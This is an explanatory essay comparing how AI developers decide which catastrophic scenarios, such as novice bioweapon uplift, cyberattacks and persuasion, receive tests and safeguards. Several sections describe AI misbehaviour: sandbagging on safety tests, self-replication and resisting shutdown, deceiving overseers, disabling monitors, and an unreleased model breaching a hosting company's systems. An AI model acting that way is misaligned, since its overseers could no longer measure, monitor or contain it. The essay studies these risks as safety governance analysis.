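# What makes a catastrophic AI scenario plausible enough to require mitigation

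## What does it mean for a scenario to be plausible enough to act on?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that regulate them, now plan for catastrophes that have never happened. People can imagine more of these than a company could prepare for, so only a few get tests, safeguards and staff. Those who choose usually say that they guard against "plausible" or "credible" scenarios, but neither word has an agreed meaning. Nuclear engineers and climate researchers face the same choice in their own fields, and all three groups make it by different rules.

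Several developers already plan for a case in which someone with a science degree and hardly any laboratory experience uses a chatbot to try to make a dangerous virus. The person asks which materials to order, follows the chatbot's instructions at the bench, asks what went wrong each time something fails, and after some months has a working pathogen. Could this happen, and must the chatbot's developer guard against it?

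Until the middle of 2025, most of the evidence on whether AI could help a novice build a virus came from written tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this left open whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work, without guidance, through five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the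 three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

Even so, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI reduces success) to 2.62. The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers work done on a computer. There, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a 4.16-fold rise in the odds of a right answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counts the two results as mixed evidence, and adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices do, because they ask better questions. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

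So it is still unknown whether a mid-2025 model could help a novice through every step of making a pathogen, but developers acted anyway. A week before the laboratory trial began, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was stepping up its safety testing because it expected successors of o3 to give novices this kind of help. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic maintains filters, access controls and security measures against the same scenario.

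A developer can have reason to restrict a chatbot before any novice has succeeded with its help, because waiting for the first success means acting too late. Trial results also come late. If a trial takes eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, the models it tested are last year's. But a scenario can be possible and still give no reason to restrict the chatbot, if a novice could get just as far with a search engine.

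### The vocabulary

The virus story is a *scenario*: a described chain of events that leads from a starting condition to a stated harm. A *threat model* is more exact. It is an account of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous capabilities, the threat model for this case has a "novice" with a basic technical background, a known biological or chemical threat, and help from the AI model that goes meaningfully beyond the tools available in 2021. (The date keeps the comparison fixed. Without it, each new model would only have to look harmless next to the previous one.)

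*Severity* is how much harm the scenario would cause, and *probability* is the chance that it happens within a stated period. *Mitigation* is anything that lowers either, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, security that stops thieves from copying the model, or a vaccine stockpile.

People often confuse four adjectives. *Possible*, the weakest, means that nothing known excludes the scenario. *Plausible* means that someone judges the scenario worth taking seriously given what is known, so its meaning depends on the test they use. OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if one can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, which requires only slightly more than being possible. Anthropic treats plausibility as a matter of degree. While the risk of sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", a simple argument that the system's abilities are too limited may be enough to show safety, but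 the developer needs more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

In engineering and regulation, a *credible* event is one that a design or plan must take into account, even if it is unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, states that a risk can be credible even if it will probably never occur, but it also warns developers against becoming "overly speculative". *Foreseeable* is closer to a legal term and depends more on what people could have known than on the event itself. A harm is foreseeable if a careful company would have seen it coming, given what it could have known at the time, so a disaster can be possible without being foreseeable. OpenAI switches to this word when it writes for regulators; its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, applies to "foreseeable and material" risks.

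### Two decisions

*Screening* is the decision whether to consider a scenario at all. *Risk acceptance* comes after measurement and mitigation, and is the decision whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is low enough to proceed. OpenAI's governance framework has separate steps for the two, with analysis in between. In the virus case, the novice scenario passed screening because it was judged worth considering. Risk acceptance is the judgement, before a release, that the filters work well enough.

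Critics can check a decision to accept a risk by reviewing the threat model and test results. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. Mistakes in screening are harder to notice because nobody measures a scenario after dropping it. A company that keeps a harmless scenario on its list can see that its tests repeatedly find no danger and how much it spends on them, but after dropping a dangerous scenario it has no test results that could alert people inside the company to the danger.

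The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, included the risk of a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, saying that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replied that society may well have to deal with much of the problem, but that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Thezvi also reported that OpenAI's o3 model, on reviewing the argument, produced a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject of research.

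Thirteen months later, a version of the category returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risks in OpenAI's governance framework (OpenAI, 2026). The company published the framework in May to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI already estimates severity and probability for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It says monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. That may be right, but leaving the category off the list for a year would also have left its approach less developed than the others.

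An incident can lead a developer to reconsider which activities are risky enough to monitor. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered highest-risk, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since expanded its monitoring. OpenAI does not say that the breach came from an unmonitored run, so the case does not prove that the original choice was a mistake.

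### Five kinds of screening test

Whoever does the screening needs a rule, and most rules are of one of these kinds:

- An identifiable causal pathway: keep the scenario if someone can describe the steps from the AI model to the harm.
- A numerical cut-off: keep it if its probability is above a set figure.
- A fixed worst case: prepare for the worst event that a written rule picks out, without estimating the odds each time.
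- Expert judgement: keep it if qualified people who have looked at the evidence think it serious.
- Failure to rule out: treat the danger as present until the evidence shows that it is absent.

The virus scenario passes the pathway test because its steps are easy to describe. It also passes the failure-to-rule-out test, because the upper end of the range that Hong and colleagues found includes the possibility that AI more than doubled a novice's success. A planner who uses a fixed worst case might ignore the novice's skill and prepare for the release of the worst known pathogen, whoever made it. Under a numerical cut-off or expert judgement, the answer depends on who is asked.

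In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It therefore tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. By September 1, further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra was at that level (*Path to Astra*). The caution was justified in this case, but a single case is little evidence of how often acting on a failure to rule out a capability leads to a false alarm.

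### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose a type of valve has stuck 12 times in 40,000 recorded operations. An engineer can estimate its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, calculate how uncertain that estimate is, and improve it with each further operation. Other probabilities have no such record behind them and express how strongly a person who has weighed the evidence expects the event. For catastrophic AI scenarios, we mostly have only judgements of this kind, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and a record of what older models did may not apply to a new one. The Frontier Model Forum draws the same contrast with nuclear engineering, where estimates often rest on how frequently components have failed. AI developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do include often come from consulting experts.

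For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. For an outbreak that kills exactly 100,000 people, those two probabilities give 5 and 1,000 expected deaths. If mitigation required a probability of at least 0.1%, the median answer would meet the threshold, but at least a quarter of the answers would not. The question covered every human-caused outbreak, whether or not AI was involved, so the 0.3% doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk.

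The same panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After the panel learned the results, its median forecast for the outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again did not change their number. This may be reasonable, because much of what decides whether an outbreak happens, such as who wants to cause one and how often laboratories have accidents, was not part of the trial. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, the median rose to 0.7%.

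The answers also drew closer together in the second round, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so part of the agreement may be imitation. The outbreak forecast is almost impossible to check, because a 2028 without an outbreak would fit a forecast of 0.005% about as well as a forecast of 1%.

### How large is "catastrophic"?

Severity needs a line as well, and developers and governments draw it in very different places.

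| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as OpenAI restates it | more than 50 deaths from a single incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| UK National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it | more than 1,000 deaths | tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
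| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | no figure | no figure |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the threshold in OpenAI's framework is at least 40 times as high as California's in lives and 200 times as high in money. A chemical attack that killed 300 people and injured few others would count as a catastrophe under California's test but not OpenAI's. (OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also covers smaller harms.) A severity threshold therefore excludes some scenarios before anyone considers how likely they are. OpenAI's threshold may change, since the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

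Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It deals with statutory figures like California's in separate compliance documents. Where it needs a firmer standard, it uses a historical event. For newly invented biological and chemical weapons, the standard is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A plain-meaning definition avoids excluding scenarios that fall just short of a death threshold, but two reasonable people can agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree on whether the policy applies.

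## How do AI developers choose which catastrophic scenarios to guard against?

AI developers require more than severity before they plan for a scenario. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic each publish a document that names the catastrophes the company prepares for. OpenAI and Meta also list the conditions a scenario must meet to be included, Google describes its method in a few sentences, and Anthropic explains its choices in separate reports. None of the four sets a minimum probability for including a scenario.

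### The four rules

OpenAI sorts dangers by what a model can do, such as help design a pathogen or break into a computer network. A capability gets regular tests, and safeguards that must be ready before release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
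- Severe: the harm would reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without the most advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same lack of skill.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

OpenAI uses the term "Tracked Categories" for capabilities that meet its criteria. The three categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose them in April 2025, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for models it released in November, lists the same three.

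The scenario in which a novice creates and releases a virus meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. The steps are easy to describe, and researchers can watch novices attempt them in a laboratory. An epidemic could kill thousands. OpenAI assumes that a novice could not have done this with the tools of 2021, and nobody can recall a virus after its release.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, starts with the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. It then works out "threat scenarios" that could lead to each outcome, and the abilities a model would need for each scenario. Its four criteria for choosing outcomes are nearly the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier Meta framework partly informed its own list, so the agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right. Meta includes measurability under "plausible" rather than making it a separate criterion.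 To count as plausible, an outcome must have a causal pathway leading to it and at least one threat scenario along that pathway that Meta can simulate. The simulation for one kind of cyberattack, for example, tests whether a model can take over a mock company network with standard defences, from first entry to final objective.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. It chose its risk domains because early research suggested that serious risks were most likely to arise there. That is the closest any of the four comes to screening by likelihood, but Google does not list its criteria, publish the ranking, or explain what makes a path "main", so outsiders can't check which paths it considered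 and dropped.

Anthropic's policy names four threat models. It also requires the company's Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, to state the criteria used to choose the risks they assess. The policy therefore sets a minimum list, and Anthropic can change its criteria for adding to that list without amending the policy. The policy does not explain why it includes these four threat models, or why cyberattacks, which the other three companies all track, have no threshold of their own.

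| Developer | How a scenario gets in | What has a full threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | meets five criteria | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Meta | meets four criteria | chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks and mass fraud; loss of control |
| Google | lies on a "main foreseeable path" to severe harm | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; acceleration of AI research |
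| Anthropic | appears in the policy, or meets criteria stated in Risk Reports | known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |

### How little "plausible" excludes

Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong one after another, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. The whole chain then has a probability of one in a million. It still counts as plausible under OpenAI's rule, because anyone can describe the pathway. OpenAI considers how likely a harm is only later, when it judges whether the safeguards for a particular release are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum is a little stricter about what counts as a credible risk, since it warns against speculation, but it doesn't require a probability either.

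The pathway test's weakness is an advantage because it keeps a scenario under consideration even when people disagree about its odds as widely as the outbreak forecasters did. But on its own it would produce an endless list, so developers have to rely mainly on the other criteria to exclude scenarios. For example, it is easy to describe how a model might help someone build a nuclear weapon, copy itself onto other computers and earn money there, or run a propaganda campaign, but OpenAI left all three off its tracked list.

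### Scenarios that are hard to test

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its list of tracked risks, partly because they are hard to make. A builder needs fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise that is not public, which suggests the scenario is unlikely. OpenAI also said that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting because so much of the knowledge is secret, but this has no bearing on how likely the scenario is.

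Meta also leaves nuclear weapons off its main list. It argues that the bottleneck is access to materials, not the expert knowledge a model could supply, and that methods for evaluating the risk are still at an early stage. Google keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in the same domain as biological ones, with a full threshold. The three companies differ in how they treat a danger that is severe, probably remote and hard to test, though they do not obviously disagree about how hard it is to obtain fissile material.

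Anthropic's policy shows the same preference for what can be tested. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which sudden progress could threaten international security, and the policy gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. For now, its evaluations cover only AI research, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there. Another reason is that the field is easier to assess than the others, but that difference does not make automated weapons research any safer.

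A good argument for requiring a test is that these frameworks rely on thresholds. If a result is above a certain level, the company must add safeguards before it goes further. Without a test, the company has nothing to compare with the threshold, and outsiders cannot catch it breaking its own rule. Meta defends its criteria on these grounds, saying that they make the framework possible to implement and let the company base its decisions on evidence.

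I find this a convincing reason not to write a threshold, but a much less convincing reason not to have safeguards. OpenAI treats the two separately. It trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, including nuclear ones, and tests whether they do, but it has not set a nuclear capability level that would delay a release.

Whether a danger is measurable also depends on which tests people have funded. Evidence on AI and virus-building went beyond written tests only because someone paid for a laboratory trial. A developer that funds no such trial for another danger can truthfully report that the danger is not yet measurable. Companies sometimes also use tests for one danger as a substitute for tests of another. OpenAI tracks chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as an indicator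 for both.

Meta has a partial safeguard for risks it cannot measure. It can assign a model its highest risk level if the model introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot "adequately characterize or bound". Uncertainty about a risk can therefore raise a model's risk level, although it makes a scenario less likely to pass the earlier screening stage. The safeguard only helps if someone at Meta notices the new risk without a test designed to find it.

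### Slow harms

The last of OpenAI's criteria, which Meta shares almost word for word, is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Sudden harms meet it, as do slow ones that nobody could feasibly stop, but harms that are both gradual and fixable do not. Meta concedes that some of the harms this excludes are catastrophic, and says its other safety processes deal with them.

This makes some sense for a document about what to do before a release. A developer can watch for a harm that builds up over years and change the product in response, but it may not get that chance with a pathogen, so testing before release matters more.

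A harm may be fixable at first but not later. Meta describes a case in which people come to rely on AI to supervise other AI, lose the skills to do it themselves, and find that they can no longer step in when a system malfunctions. They could reverse this in the first few years by training more staff, but not by the end. Whether the scenario is "irremediable" therefore depends on when one asks, and a safeguard would be cheapest in the early years, when the scenario looks most fixable. "Feasible" is similarly unclear, because the criterion does not specify whether a remedy counts if no government or company will pay for it.

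Meta's list suggests there is room for discretion. It includes fraud on a huge scale, in which AI runs fake accounts, wins victims' trust over long conversations and launders the proceeds. The losses would accumulate one victim at a time. Perhaps Meta counts these losses as irremediable because stolen money is hard to recover once criminals have moved it through enough accounts, but it doesn't explain its reasoning. Many other gradual harms would also qualify under a reading that broad.

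### New compared with what?

A model adds no danger if it only gives people information they could already find in a library. The term "net new" is meant to exclude such cases. It depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what existing tools or other models already make possible. To calculate marginal risk, a developer must choose a baseline, which can either stay fixed or change over time.

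Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a pathogen without AI, and each year's new model adds one percentage point. After ten years the chance is 11%, but a developer that compares each model only with last year's will find a small increase every time. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The developer would see the whole increase if it compared each model with the original 1% baseline.

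A moving baseline serves a different purpose, which is to judge whether a restriction would do any good. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same help with no safeguards, a developer that restricts its own chatbot inconveniences its customers and hardly slows down an attacker. The four companies therefore use one baseline to define the danger and another, at a later stage, to decide how much to do about it.

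| Developer | Baseline for the danger | How other developers' models come in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | tools available as of 2021 | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Meta | existing tools, without general-purpose AI | the comparison group in its trials may use existing AI models |
| Google | a world without generative AI | Google may judge the added risk low if similar models are available with few safeguards |
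| Anthropic | for new weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic may cite rivals' risks to justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |

Meta uses two baselines that are easy to confuse. It decides whether an outcome is net new by imagining a world without general-purpose AI, but it defines an "uplift study" as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A danger could therefore count as net new but appear small in an uplift study, because the comparison group already had a chatbot nearly as good. Hong and colleagues ran this kind of trial but gave their comparison group only the internet.

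Meta has loosened another part of its marginal test. In its 2025 framework, Meta mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which a model that only matched a competitor's could hardly do. In the 2026 version, it mainly asks whether the model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model may therefore count even if another would have served the attacker as well.

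OpenAI will lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, finds that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a rival without such a rule weakened its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above the rival's, as long as it judged that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

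Anthropic says it rewrote its policy in 2026 because of this problem. It used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful company paused while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. But it also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they account for a small share of the total risk. If it justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

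### Mass persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is the clearest case of a company applying these criteria to a danger it already tracked. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its written rules for model behaviour, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence campaigns.

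In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to label the origin of images and other media, and its support for state laws on the same subject. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed.

Measurement was a more likely obstacle than plausibility or novelty. Researchers can ask people about their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot, but it is hard to infer from the answers how chatbots would affect the outcome of an election. Plausibility was surely not the obstacle, and novelty probably was not either. Propaganda is old, but the definition of "net new" takes scale and cost into account, and nobody in 2021 could afford a skilled persuader for each of ten million voters.

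OpenAI's wording most directly concerns severity. Its definition of severe harm covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so it excludes a stolen election unless a war or an economic collapse follows. The argument about society's response also relates to the last criterion, because a harm that society can repair is not irremediable.

In objecting to the removal, thezvi pointed to the most serious level in the old framework, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. According to thezvi, OpenAI's o3 model called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the distinction between a coherent argument and a convincing one is useful. OpenAI's argument works fairly well for ordinary influence campaigns, where labels and platform rules can do some good, but badly for the most serious level.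 A label showing where a photograph came from doesn't help someone being persuaded by a chatbot in a private conversation, and a system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could also persuade the people in charge of those safeguards.

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own, and kept it in the 2026 version. A model meets Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

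Google also accepts most of what OpenAI said about the danger. It notes that the harm would develop more slowly than in other scenarios and that society can defend itself. Unlike OpenAI, it treats these facts as reasons against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, and keeps the scenario on its list. I think this is the better use of them. How fast a harm develops and how well society can respond are good guides to how burdensome a safeguard should be, and a company that keeps the scenario on its list continues to learn about both. However, keeping the scenario also means that Google has to test for a threshold that uses words such as "substantially", which two evaluators could easily read differently.

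The governance framework OpenAI wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation. But OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and it has not returned persuasion to that framework's list of tracked risks. Neither Meta nor Anthropic has a threshold for persuasion.

### Where the rejected scenarios go

A scenario that fails screening need not disappear. OpenAI has a second list, of Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons it has four entries:

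- Long-range autonomy: the model carries out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging: the model behaves differently in safety tests from how it would in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: the model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources on its own.
- Undermining safeguards: the model deceives its overseers or sabotages the measures meant to control it.

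For its Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries where it can. Some of these categories can also affect a release. OpenAI's listed response for long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, if the model has reached a high level in a tracked category. For sandbagging, the company may assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored. For autonomous replication, the listed response is to move it to the tracked list. OpenAI sets no date or test result that would trigger the move, and nineteen months later the tracked list had not grown. OpenAI included persuasion in neither the tracked list nor the Research Categories.

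Meta keeps a similar list of outcomes that may be catastrophic but are too hard to evaluate with current, immature methods. One is "physical autonomy", which includes an AI directing swarms of commercial drones to kill people or destroy infrastructure. Meta suggests starting with a simple task in a simulator, such as flying a drone from down the street to land on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If the model fails, Meta may conclude that it couldn't do the task in the real world either. This is an easy way to begin measuring the danger, and it suggests that evaluations are sometimes immature because nobody has yet built a simple test.

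Google's lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels it introduced in April 2026, covers harms that would be "significant but not severe". These scenarios are too small for Google's main thresholds, whereas those on OpenAI's and Meta's second lists are mostly too poorly understood. A model that could help people with modest resources carry out a smaller chemical attack might reach this level. Google would then have to assess the remaining risk before release, but would not need the full safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) that a Critical Capability Level requires. Google gives no figures for either "significant" or "severe".

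### Loss of control

The criteria suit scenarios in which an attacker uses a weapon better than those in which an AI system escapes human control. Nobody can list everything such a system might do, and developers cannot simulate the pathway to an outcome they have not foreseen. Meta added loss of control to its main list in 2026 by changing what it tracks. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with the potential for significant real-world impact, and cannot feasibly regain the ability to do so.

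Meta observed that many routes to this situation involve the failure of the same few controls, so it aims to prevent those failures. A developer can check its controls without predicting what a model would do if they failed. Meta currently tracks two failures. In the first, the company can no longer judge whether a model is safe before release, either because new abilities appear faster than it can test them or because the model behaves differently when tested. In the second, it can no longer monitor a model in operation, because the model disables the monitors or learns to behave in ways they do not detect.

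Meta can test for both. It starts with fairly simple checks of whether a model can complete programming tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, selectively change its test results when evaluators set up a situation designed to make it do so, and work on a conflicting side task while still doing its main job well. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder, more realistic versions, in which it also has to avoid detection. Meta also measures the model's inclinations, including how prone it is to deception, because a model that could evade a monitor may never try.

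The weak point in Meta's approach is its assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended. Meta assumes this because it thinks it unrealistic to expect such a system to behave well forever. It does not simulate the steps from a failed monitor to a catastrophe, and its tests cover only the controls, so the results provide no evidence that uncontrolled AI would be catastrophic. The approach still seems sensible to me, because a company needs to know whether its monitoring works even if the worst predictions about AI are wrong, and testing lets it find out before any harm occurs.

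Anthropic also focuses on a step before the catastrophe itself. Its threat model for misaligned AI is sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by a system that interferes with how its successors are trained. Google sets its first threshold where a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

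Meta left two other control failures on its list for further research: people gradually losing the capacity to oversee AI, and AI getting past the boundaries an organisation has set. After the Hugging Face breach a few months later, OpenAI began to run model-written code in stronger isolation and to cut off riskier research work from the internet. OpenAI could take both steps without a mature threat model or a validated test.

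## How much evidence must there be before a developer adds safeguards?

A developer can keep a scenario on its list for years without changing how it handles any of its models. It adds safeguards only when a model seems able to help bring the scenario about. How sure the developer must be varies between companies, and sometimes between versions of the same policy.

### From a listed scenario to a safeguard

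OpenAI's biology tests show the usual steps. The company starts with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Testing this directly would take a laboratory trial for every model, so evaluators mostly rely on substitutes, such as 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. They then choose a score that would worry them, which in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieved. Astra scored 55.78%. Finally, people at the company weigh this result with others and decide whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold.

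A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may act too late. Users find better ways to use a model after its release, and the developer may train a much stronger one before running the tests again. Some developers therefore keep a *safety buffer*, a gap between the level of ability that triggers a response and the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. The company repeated its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, so if a model tested just below the warning level, there would be another test before further growth could cross the whole buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how fast models would improve, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine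 how large the buffer should be.

Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. If models improve too quickly for the gap between the two to be sufficient, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company that wants to release a model has a motive to conclude that it was.

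### Two burdens of proof

A developer can add safeguards only once it has shown that a model has a dangerous capability, or it can add them unless it has shown that the model lacks that capability. The second, stricter rule is called the "cannot rule out" standard. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is inconclusive, so the choice doesn't matter for a very weak model or for one that has already shown the capability in testing.

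The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues neither proved that AI helps novices nor excluded a large benefit. A developer that acts only on proof would therefore have no reason to add safeguards based on these results, while one that follows the "cannot rule out" standard would have no reason to remove them.

Anthropic adopted the stricter rule in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. At the time, it sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version of the rule in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might be close to a threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, even if nobody had shown that it had crossed one.

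OpenAI follows a similar practice. It writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It gives this as an example of a safety margin.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

OpenAI also warns that a low score on some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not establish that a model has it. This is because most tests are easier than the real task. A chatbot that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, but one that can explain it may still be of little use to someone who spills the samples.

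Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could guide a novice successfully. A model with that ability would beat the test's cut-off 95% of the time, and a model without it would do so half the time. If the model scores below the cut-off, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 2%, which nearly rules out the ability. If it scores above, the estimate should rise only to 32%. The "cannot rule out" standard would then require safeguards, because the model might still have the ability.

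A test *saturates* when nearly every new model does well on it. If models without the ability also beat the cut-off 95% of the time, then by the same calculation a high score leaves the evaluator's estimate at 20%, where it started, and the developer still can't rule out the ability.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well and the testers knew how to bring out its full ability. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what its models can do. Its models also refuse some biology questions because of their safety training, so the company counts each refusal as correct, which raises Astra's virology score from 55.78% to 63.11%. A model that deliberately did badly would be harder to correct for.

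### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons. It had ruled this out for its earlier models, but it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters on dangerous conversations, limits on who could bypass the filters, and better protection against theft of the model.

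Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that same month, on 14 May, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that a few employees hardly affected it. The argument is reasonable and Anthropic published it, but the company was also making its safeguards easier to achieve around the time it needed them.

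According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguard filters that it had missed for eleven months, and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

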